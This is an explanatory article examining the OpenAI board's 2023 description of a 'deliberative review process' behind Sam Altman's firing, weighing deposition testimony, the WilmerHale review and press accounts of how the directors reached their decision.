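# The OpenAI board's phrase "deliberative review process" in its 2023 firing of Sam Altman

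## What OpenAI's board announced on 17 November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned to the job within five days. The board gave its reasons in a short post on the company's website, "OpenAI announces leadership transition", and people have argued over one sentence of it ever since. In that sentence, the board said Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process by the board", which had found that he was "not consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered them in carrying out their duties (OpenAI, 2023).

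That sentence packs together three claims:

1. The board had carried out a review, and the review was deliberative, meaning that the directors had discussed and weighed the matter before they decided.
2. The review had reached a conclusion, which was that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board.
3. His lack of candour had got in the way of the board's own job of overseeing the company.

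Only the claim about a review concerns the board's conduct, and the rest concern Altman's. These claims need separate evidence, since even a careful board can misjudge a person. Evidence that Altman misled the directors does not show that they reviewed his conduct thoroughly, and evidence that they hurried does not clear him.

The phrase "not consistently candid" stops short of calling Altman a liar, and "consistently" points to a habit more than to any one falsehood. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that a "pattern of behavior" led to the firing, rather than any single act (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

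### What the announcement left out

The post has seven paragraphs, but only two sentences give the reasons for the firing. Most of the rest covers the succession and OpenAI's history and mission. The post gives no example of anything Altman had misstated or withheld. It also leaves out when the review began, what the directors had read, whom they had interviewed and whether Altman had a chance to respond. It identifies the reviewer only with the words "by the board", which don't suggest that an outside investigator was involved.

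The directors had particular incidents in mind, but the public heard about none of them on 17 November. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published an extract from the sworn testimony of the director Tasha McCauley, in which a lawyer listed six incidents and she agreed that each had played a part in the firing. They included Altman's failure to tell the board before ChatGPT's release, and what the lawyer called his "misrepresentation" that OpenAI's legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, could skip review by the company's internal safety board.

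On Saturday, 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board (Oreskovic, 2023, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*). Lightcap was not a director, and his memo is hard to reconcile with McCauley's testimony, since four of the six incidents she described concerned safety reviews or the search for a safety expert to join the board.

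The directors issued a further statement on the Sunday, writing that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". This repeated, more bluntly, the complaint about candour and its effect on oversight. The passages Field (2026) quotes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* do not mention a review.

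### Who could fire Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, leaving the nonprofit in control of the new commercial business. The nonprofit's board, which fired Altman, had a stated duty to the organisation's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities generally) benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2023) reported, based on a map of the corporate structure from late 2022, that the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and investors. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

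In November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, its president and chair Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the independent directors held equity in OpenAI. Sutskever held some, and Heath reports a text exchange from the time that put his vested shares at $4 billion.

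Sutskever sided with the three independent directors. OpenAI later called these four "the prior board" in its statements. They held four of the six votes, and The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains that the company's bylaws required only a majority. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left the board earlier in 2023. If they had stayed, the same four people would have been one vote short of a majority on a board of nine.

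The bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let directors remove any fellow director, including the chair, at any time and "with or without cause", according to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI's Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a repost of a WIRED article. A majority could do this without a meeting or warning by written consent, a document recording the decision and signed by enough directors.

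A power to remove someone without cause carries no duty to review anything first. If the 2016 rules still applied in 2023, as the press coverage assumed, the four directors could have removed Altman with a signed page and no stated reason. "Deliberative review process" is therefore the board's own description of what it had done, not the name of a procedure in OpenAI's rules. Anyone who wants to test that description has to find out what the directors did.

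OpenAI has since raised the threshold for firing its chief executive. Bylaws from October 2025 require the agreement of two-thirds of the non-employee directors of its for-profit company, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The article relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Elon Musk.

### The five days

Field reports that on Thursday 16 November, after weeks of private discussion, the four directors signed a document without Altman's knowledge that ended his employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Murati heard the news that night. Some press accounts, including Fortune (2024), describe the board as firing Altman in a virtual meeting on 17 November, but the signed document suggests that the directors had already made the decision and used the meeting to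 tell him.

At about noon San Francisco time on the Friday, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas, where he was attending a Formula 1 race. Sutskever read him a brief statement. Altman later testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

Brockman was not on the call and, according to his own post (Fortune, 2023), had not known it would happen. The board announced that he would step down as chair but stay at the company, "reporting to the CEO". He resigned within hours. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) quoted him the next morning as writing that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". Microsoft had learned of the plan only moments before the directors carried it out.

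The board had written that it expected "a seamless transition", but executives and investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On Sunday the directors passed over Altman and Murati and chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman a post, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow him there. The signatories included Sutskever, who had read out the dismissal three days earlier.

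Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. According to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, the settlement also committed the new board to an independent investigation of the firing. The law firm WilmerHale later carried it out.

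### Who wrote the phrase

Who wrote the phrase "deliberative review process" does not appear to be public. The announcement is unsigned, but it lists the four directors who remained after Altman and Brockman had gone, and it went out in their name. The same four had signed the termination document the day before.

The directors were already using the "candid" wording on the call with Altman, before the blog post went up. Altman testified that he objected to announcing his removal in a blog post. He recalled telling them, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," and said they replied that it was too late to stop. This account comes from the man they fired, two and a half years later, but it is consistent with a termination document signed the day before. The directors seem to have settled on their central accusation, and on publishing it, before Altman had any chance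 to respond to the wording.

The directors said so little because they followed legal advice on what to publish. Neither the advice nor the name of whoever gave it seems to have been made public. Legal caution would explain why the announcement gave no examples, since a board that publishes a specific accusation against a named executive has to be ready to defend it. It explains less well why the announcement described the process, because under the bylaws the directors could have announced only that they had lost confidence in Altman. One guess is that somebody wanted to reassure employees and investors that the firing was not done on a whim.

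### *Musk v. Altman*

Much of the evidence about the phrase came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it money in its early years and left its board in 2018. The trial opened in late April 2026 in federal court in Oakland, with Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and Taylor among the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

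The firing came up in the case largely because Altman's honesty was at issue. Heath reports that when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, she said part of it was about whether a jury would find the witnesses credible. Thousands of pages of evidence became public before the trial, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley. A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial and may later show to the jury. In May the jurors watched Toner and Murati testify on video.

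Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios noted. OpenAI's lawyers had an interest in making the directors who fired him look careless. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records questioning on 1 October 2025, shows both aims. Steven Molo, for Musk, questioned Sutskever about the accusations in a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever had sent to the independent directors in autumn 2023. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, asked him what he now thought of the process that had led to the removal. Sutskever's own lawyer objected that the board's process had no bearing on the lawsuit. Eddy answered that a magistrate had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant, and continued her questioning.

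The testimony is sworn, but lawyers with a stake in the answers chose the questions, and the witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier. Sutskever thought D'Angelo had "most likely" asked him to prepare the memo, but could not recall when. A few questions later, he said all three independent directors might have asked together.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had brought his claims after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, had expired. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's claims did not cover whether the board had reviewed Altman's conduct with care or was right about him.

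## The case that the board did deliberate

The former directors have defended the firing as a response to many incidents, which they discussed for weeks before voting. Toner made this case on a TED podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said he could always give an innocent explanation for any one episode, but all four directors eventually concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). In December 2023 she had said the firing was meant to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission (Fortune, 2023).

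If Toner is right about the reasons, the decision needed some deliberation. A board that catches its chief executive in one flagrant lie can act the same day, but directors who think no single episode is enough have to collect several and judge whether together they justify dismissal.

Toner repeated the argument under oath in a video deposition, which the jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched on 6 May 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She called the "pattern of behavior" a "phrase we used" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026), which suggests the directors had agreed on this description. In a longer version of her answer, she also cited Altman's "manipulation of board processes" and concerns that two members of his inner management team had brought to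 the board (Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*). The two were evidently Sutskever and Murati, since Toner also testified that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

McCauley's deposition, which the jury saw the next day, was similar. She said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior OpenAI leaders had expressed. She also described "repeated crisis events" stemming from his behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, according to Piedmont Exedra. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

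Both women were defending their own conduct, and their testimony is better evidence of why the directors acted than of how they reached their decision. They could have sorted their complaints into categories after the firing. The WilmerHale review later found that the announcement had accurately stated the prior board's decision and reasons, but that finding is also mostly about why the board acted. The former directors need dates to show that they weighed the complaints before they voted.

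### The autumn of 2023

The dates come from sworn testimony, Toner's unsworn podcast interview, and press reports. One of the two main press accounts is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 25 people. The other is an excerpt, published in March 2025, from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, and the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, summarise the excerpt.

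| When | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 or earlier | Sutskever begins to consider Altman's removal | Testimony: Sutskever |
| Summer 2023 | The board discovers that Altman owns OpenAI's startup investment fund | Reporting: Al-Sibai |
| September 2023 | Altman meets investors in the Middle East about a chip project, and directors worry that he is not sharing all his plans | Reporting: Honolulu Star-Advertiser |
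| Before the memo, no firm date | Sutskever takes his concerns to Toner, and directors talk to Murati | Testimony: Toner and Sutskever for the approach, Toner for the talks with Murati |
| October 2023 | Toner publishes a paper that praises Anthropic, a rival company, and Altman complains to her about it | Testimony for the paper (Sutskever), reporting for the complaint |
| Late October 2023 | The directors are already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman | Toner's podcast interview, unsworn |
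| Autumn 2023, no firm date | The independent directors ask Sutskever for screenshots, and he sends them the memo | Testimony for the events (Sutskever), reporting for the season |
| 16 November 2023 | The four directors vote on a video call and sign the document that ends Altman's employment | Reporting for the call, trial evidence for the document |

Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever approached her. This was unusual, as Sutskever said in his deposition that he had dealt with her "not too frequently" in 2023. According to Hagey's account, as relayed by Al-Sibai, he suggested that she talk to Murati. Field reports that Toner described the conversations that followed as "a significant factor" in the decision, and complained that Murati later seemed uninterested in telling her own team so.

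Toner said on the podcast that in late October the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about whether they had to fire Altman, which is the most useful date for the former directors' case. She was describing an episode that followed her paper. According to people who spoke to the New York Times, Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and McCauley called this "absolutely false" when her colleagues asked her. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the account differed significantly from Altman's memory of the conversations. If Toner's timing is right, the quarrel over her paper didn't start the discussions, and the directors had talked seriously for at least two to three weeks before they voted. The New York Times reported months of private conversation. Toner was recalling the date seven months later and had a reputation to protect, but the date fits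 the rest of the sequence.

For their final meeting, on the afternoon of 16 November, the directors dialled in from Washington, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and voted one by one to remove Altman. The call lasted 15 minutes. Its length is weak evidence either way about whether they deliberated, because people who have been arguing about something for weeks don't need long to vote on it.

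The four directors were not natural allies either. Sutskever testified that he had found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing her from the board. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

Sutskever's interest in replacing Altman went back much further. Asked in his deposition how long he had been considering it, he answered, "At least a year." He was describing his own opinion, not a year-long review by the board. He rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman, and it became feasible only after several directors left in 2023. Nothing in this answer suggests that he spent that year gathering evidence with the other directors, or that they were also considering removing Altman. If anything, his answer slightly weakens the case for deliberation,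 because he wrote the board's main document and had reached his view long before anyone asked him to write it.

A better argument for the former directors is that they were witnesses themselves. The announcement accused Altman of a lack of candour with the board, and the directors knew what he had and had not told them. They knew without interviewing anyone, for example, that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. They also checked at least two of Altman's statements. They asked McCauley whether she had said what Altman attributed to her. And when Altman claimed that the company's joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, Toner found that it had approved only one, according to Zvi's summary of Hagey's account. These were real checks, but they covered only part of what the directors relied on. The Sutskever memo dealt largely with how Altman treated his executives,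 and for that the directors depended on other people.

### How Sutskever made the memo

Sutskever testified in his deposition that before writing the memo, he had discussed its subject matter with the independent directors and told them he thought Altman was lying. He said they were concerned and asked him for supporting screenshots. This helps the case for deliberation, because the directors asked for documents supporting a serious accusation before they acted on it.

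Sutskever gave the directors a 52-page document. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. The announcement's milder wording about candour may be partly based on that accusation.

Sutskever said that he had been "pretty careful", and that he wanted to build up a picture from many small pieces of evidence. The pieces were of quite different kinds:

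- **Screenshots of messages.** Most or all of them came from Murati. The section on GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board relied entirely on hers. The memo also had texts between Altman and Brockman, which Sutskever thought had come from her too.
- **Murati's written review of Altman.** Sutskever included screenshots of it. Another section dealt with what he called "subtle retaliation" by Altman after she gave him feedback.
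- **Sutskever's own experience.** He wrote that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.
- **Second-hand stories.** One was that the startup incubator Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap.

So the memo depended on Murati more than its authorship suggests. Toner was right that two members of Altman's management team had raised concerns, but most of the written evidence came from one of them. Sutskever did not check the claims he had received secondhand. But the independent directors did not have to rely on him alone for Murati's complaints, because they had talked to her themselves. Her complaints also predated 2023. Field describes a September 2022 document, apparently meant for Altman to read,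 in which Murati listed her objections to his management. In her deposition, she stood by the criticisms but described them as "completely management related", which supports the memo's picture of a badly run executive team better than it supports the charge of lying.

The memo was also advocacy. Sutskever testified that by the time he sent it, he thought the right response was "termination". Deliberation can start from a one-sided document if somebody checks its claims.

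He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He thought Murati had probably seen the final version, but he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it. He wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent that to the board too.

The second memo, about Brockman, probably explains why the published page counts differ. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages in autumn 2023, drawing on Slack messages and human resources documents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* describes these as memos, in the plural, about both Altman and Brockman. The 52-page exhibit in the deposition was about Altman. A fairly safe inference from these descriptions is that the 70 pages consist of the Altman memo and a Brockman memo of somewhat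 under 20 pages. When the deposition took place in October 2025, Musk's lawyers did not have the Brockman memo, and Sutskever's lawyers confirmed only that copies existed.

### Why the directors kept Altman in the dark

Altman knew nothing of this, and the former directors say that was deliberate. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not sent Altman the memo because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The Decoder reports that all four directors agreed the removal had to be quick and take Altman by surprise, because he would otherwise do everything he could to prevent it. The New York Times also describes their fear that he would rally his network against them.

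The directors had some grounds for discretion. They believed that Altman had just tried to get Toner off the board with a false story about McCauley. They had also been arguing with him for months over who should fill three empty seats, and three new directors friendly to him would have cost the group its majority. Murati also had reason to want discretion. According to Hagey's account, as Zvi gives it, after she criticised Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said that she would not share her feedback with the board. The way Altman won his job back also supports the directors' caution.

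Secrecy is a good explanation of why nobody warned Altman, but a weaker one for any failure to question the people Sutskever named in the memo. He had suggested that the directors speak to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and had listed a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had spoken to McGrew or Ryder, and to his knowledge no director had spoken to Welinder. The independent directors may have done more than he knew.

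The need for secrecy may partly explain why the board did not consult more people. Each extra conversation was another chance for Altman to learn of the plan, and some possible witnesses might have told him. Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose advice on GPT-4 Turbo Altman had allegedly misreported, could have quickly settled what that advice was. But on the day of the firing, Kwon accused the directors of violating their duties to the company. If he had guessed in early November why they were asking, he might well have told Altman.

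But the directors had already taken a bigger risk with Murati. She worked directly under Altman and knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, and the firing still surprised him. They could also have asked narrow questions without mentioning dismissal. A director who asks the company's lawyer whether a new model needs a safety review is doing ordinary board work, and Toner had already looked into the GPT-4 approvals without giving anything away. Murati did not think the secrecy had produced a sound result. Lopatto and Field quote her testimony that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

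When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He did not give secrecy as the reason either, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about approaching those people. If the directors had avoided these witnesses for fear of a leak, they would probably have discussed that risk with him.

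## The case that the process was rushed

The law firm WilmerHale provided the closest thing to an outside judgement of the board's process. A Special Committee of OpenAI's new board hired the firm on 8 December 2023 to examine the firing. Over the next three months, its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, that board's advisers and OpenAI executives. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024.

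The findings on the process were mostly unfavourable. The prior board had carried out its decision "on an abridged timeframe", without telling key stakeholders in advance, "without a full inquiry" and without giving Altman an opportunity to address its concerns.

These complaints are of two kinds, which later critics often conflated. The lack of a full inquiry and the failure to hear Altman concern whether the directors knew enough to judge him, while the short timeframe and lack of notice concern how they carried out a decision they had already made. WilmerHale's word "abridged" applies to how the board carried out the decision, so the finding is compatible with the former directors' account of several weeks of discussion beforehand.

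Other findings were more favourable to the prior board. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had believed the firing would ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever likewise testified in his deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is not the same as finding that he had been candid.

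### Whether WilmerHale endorsed the phrase

As worded, the finding about accuracy covers the directors' decision and their rationale, but not how they reached the decision, so it doesn't extend to the words "deliberative review process". WilmerHale's lawyers had the whole post and could have confirmed its description of the process too, but nothing in OpenAI's summary indicates that they did.

The findings rule out a review in which the directors heard both sides, but they don't refute the phrase "deliberative review process". A review doesn't have to be a full inquiry, and directors can deliberate at length over incomplete evidence.

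Even the endorsement of the board's "rationales" means only that the directors gave their real reasons. In its summary, OpenAI attributed the firing to a "loss of trust" between Altman and the board, and left open whether he had in fact misled them.

This argument depends heavily on a few words in a summary published by OpenAI, WilmerHale's client. Outsiders have no fuller text to check them against.

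### The dispute over the review

The investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. WilmerHale briefed the Special Committee several times, and OpenAI gave the public six paragraphs. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, a New Yorker reporter, contrasted this with the long reports WilmerHale published on Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals. He said some people inside OpenAI felt things were "deliberately not documented".

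The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes more from the New Yorker article by Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Many current and former employees told the reporters that the lack of disclosure had shocked them. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called that claim "an absolute, outright lie". A director who missed the briefings would have had no report to read instead. Some board members told the reporters that doubts about the review could lead to "a need for another investigation".

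Critics also object to who oversaw the review. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, which Altman helped shape. Field reports that during the crisis Altman texted Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had turned down a board "configuration" that D'Angelo was trying to arrange. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that the jury in *Musk v. Altman* also saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed new directors.

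The scope of the review is also disputed. Zvi, a harsh critic of Altman, takes the New Yorker article to show that Taylor and Summers limited the investigation to possible crimes and were looking for a way to acquit Altman. He calls the investigation "mostly fake". OpenAI, describing its own investigation, said it also covered the management and governance issues brought to the prior board's attention and others that WilmerHale identified itself.

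Shivon Zilis, who had left the board earlier in 2023, testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened, as Lopatto and Field report. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit.

Defenders of the review can point to its scale and to the cooperation of the people it judged. Taylor and Summers published a defense of it in May 2024, writing that it had found that no AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. This didn't fully answer Toner's charge that Altman had been dishonest with the board. It is also hard to reconcile with McCauley's testimony that incidents involving safety reviews had contributed to the firing. The accounts are consistent only if the directors objected to what Altman told them about those reviews, not to the safety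 of the products.

Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had been "too removed" from the investigation to judge its integrity.

Two directors who owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman had reasons to favor him over the people who fired him. That should lower confidence in the findings that his conduct did not require removal and that the board acted hastily. But the finding of haste has other support. The former directors agree that they gave Altman no warning, and one of them has testified that he checked little of the evidence.

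### Sutskever on the inquiry

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever at his deposition on 1 October 2025 whether the process before Altman's removal had been correct. "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed," he replied. He blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

Eddy then asked him about the claims he had accepted from Murati without checking. He had not asked Lightcap about the Y Combinator story. He had relied only on Murati when he wrote that Brockman was "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe, and had never asked Brockman about it. He also had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on Altman's meetings with Murati. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

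Sutskever's answers about GPT-4 Turbo were the most awkward for the prior board, because McCauley had agreed that this episode played a part in the firing. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, the lawyer whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported. He did not know whether the model had gone through the internal safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though he had thought he did at the time. He now regarded secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

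These answers cast much more doubt on the inquiry than on the accusations, which could still be true even if no one had checked them. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view about GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever said no. That answer does not reaffirm the whole memo, but he retracted nothing. At the trial on 11 May 2026, he repeated the memo's accusation that Altman lied and said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

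Sutskever's interests conflict. He was answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer. He still had a stake in the company, which he valued at about $7 billion at the trial, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he also runs a rival AI company, Safe Superintelligence, and he was admitting to failings in his own work, which makes the admissions more believable.

He was less willing to share the blame for the board's inexperience, although he had been one of the four directors who fired Altman. At the trial he said the process "seemed rushed", that "this set of board members weren't so experienced in these matters", and that "they" had received poor legal advice, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*.

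Some of Sutskever's trial testimony suggests the process was not rushed. Reuters reports that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, he had said only that he *considered* removing Altman for that long, and Reuters may have confused this with his later collecting of screenshots. If he did collect evidence for a year, that was one director's preparation, and the lack of checking is harder to excuse because he had time to call Lightcap. "Rushed" may not even be the right word for this part of the failure, since checking "didn't occur" to him and more time would not have helped.

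Altman got something like a hearing only after the board had decided to fire him. In the New Yorker's account, which Zvi quotes, the directors pressed him on a tense call after the firing to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this. If the account is right, it gives some support to the directors' view of him. But it counts more strongly against their process, because they evidently thought his response was worth having and asked for it too late to affect the decision.

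### Murati's judgement of the process

Murati supplied most of the written evidence but objected to what the board did with it. In video testimony that the jury saw on 6 May 2026, she called the process untrustworthy and said the board "wasn't transparent" about the firing. She had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified that Altman had at times deceived her, so she was not simply defending him.

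But her own role is unclear. Sutskever testified at the trial that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". The directors also gave her more of an explanation than her testimony might suggest. In the early hours of Monday 20 November, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She may have found the reasons inadequate, or thought the explanation came too late.

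Field reports that, in Toner's account, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and did not see that her own support would have helped to do that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner had an obvious reason to blame someone else for the board's defeat, but an endorsement from the main source of the complaints might well have changed how employees saw the firing.

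Murati also objected to the damage to OpenAI, which she testified had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that the company would probably have broken up if she had not moved quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of Bloomberg's coverage. She may be right, but a thorough inquiry could have led to the same revolt if the board had announced its result the same way.

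### Notice and explanation

Nadella told the jury that the firing was "amateur city as far as I'm concerned". He said a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He also said that when he asked why the board had fired Altman, it "never gave me a specific answer". He agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for firing a chief executive, the Financial Times reports.

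Nadella could not judge how well the directors had examined the evidence, and he had interests of his own in the dispute. Microsoft was a defendant in the case and owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth just over $200 billion. He had also spent the weekend of the firing helping Altman. His testimony is good evidence that the board explained itself badly to its most important partner.

Outside experts had made similar criticisms within three days of the firing. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, listed an unusual corporate structure, a small and inexperienced board, the exclusion of Brockman as chair, a clumsy Friday-afternoon announcement and the failure to keep investors informed, though she noted that the board had no obligation to consult them. None of the five missteps concerned the evidence against Altman, which outsiders could not yet assess. Jo-Ellen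 Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, told her that the directors might have made the right decision but undermined their own goals by carrying it out poorly.

The directors seem to have planned very little beyond the firing itself. Their interim chief executive was soon working for Altman's return. On Saturday or Sunday, they were on a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. He also said at the trial that he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and had not known at first of Microsoft's proposal to hire OpenAI's staff. The directors may still have prepared carefully for the decision itself, but his remark about inexperience is easy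 to believe.

By Monday the staff were openly opposing the board, and more than 750 employees eventually signed a letter to it, with Murati's name first. They wrote that "the process" by which the directors had removed Altman and Brockman "has jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They also objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days and had never given written evidence for its allegations.

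Although the letter used the word "process", most of the signatories could not have known how the directors had reached their decision. They were judging its effects and the board's refusal to explain it. The complaint about written evidence is odd in hindsight, because the directors had a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, who signed the letter. Sutskever said publicly that day that he deeply regretted his role (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Since he later repeated his accusations under oath, his regret is better evidence that the firing went badly than that he had changed his mind about Altman.

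Emmett Shear, whom the same directors had just made chief executive, also criticised how they had removed Altman. He wrote on X that the process and communications had gone very badly and had seriously damaged trust. But he did not reject the board's reasons, which he said he had checked before accepting the job. He said they did not involve a specific disagreement about safety. He promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to examine the whole process and produce a full report, but Altman returned before Shear could hire one.

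## What the phrase was taken to mean, and how it was reused

Shear promised roughly the kind of investigation that a reader of the announcement might have assumed was already finished, because the directors had written of a "review process" and a conclusion. Whether the directors described their own conduct truthfully depends largely on what those words mean.

The phrase could mean only that the directors had discussed the matter carefully before they voted, or that they had run an investigation in which someone gathered evidence, tested it and heard Altman's side.

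People who agree on nearly all the facts about the autumn of 2023 can still disagree about whether the phrase was accurate. Toner's account of several weeks of serious talks supports the narrow claim that the board deliberated before firing Altman. WilmerHale's finding that the directors acted "without a full inquiry" counts against the broader claim that they conducted a thorough review.

The wording gives some support to both readings. "Deliberative" is an odd word for fact-finding, and a board that had investigated would more likely have written "thorough" or "independent". But "review process" is a formal phrase for a series of private conversations, and most readers of a notice accusing a chief executive of a lack of candour would expect that somebody had checked the accusation.

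The words "which concluded", which follow "a deliberative review process by the board", are also ambiguous, since they can refer to the board or to the process. If they refer to the process, the conclusion sounds more like a finding than a decision made by four people.

### Why a board might choose such words

Two months after the firing, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the announcement as "meticulously worded to emphasize the duty of care", which obliges directors to inform themselves reasonably before they make a business decision. The firm took the words about a review as a signal that the directors had met that duty.

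Foley & Lardner cited nobody who had worked on the announcement, so this is an informed guess about the drafters' intentions. The guess is plausible because the directors had taken legal advice on what to publish.

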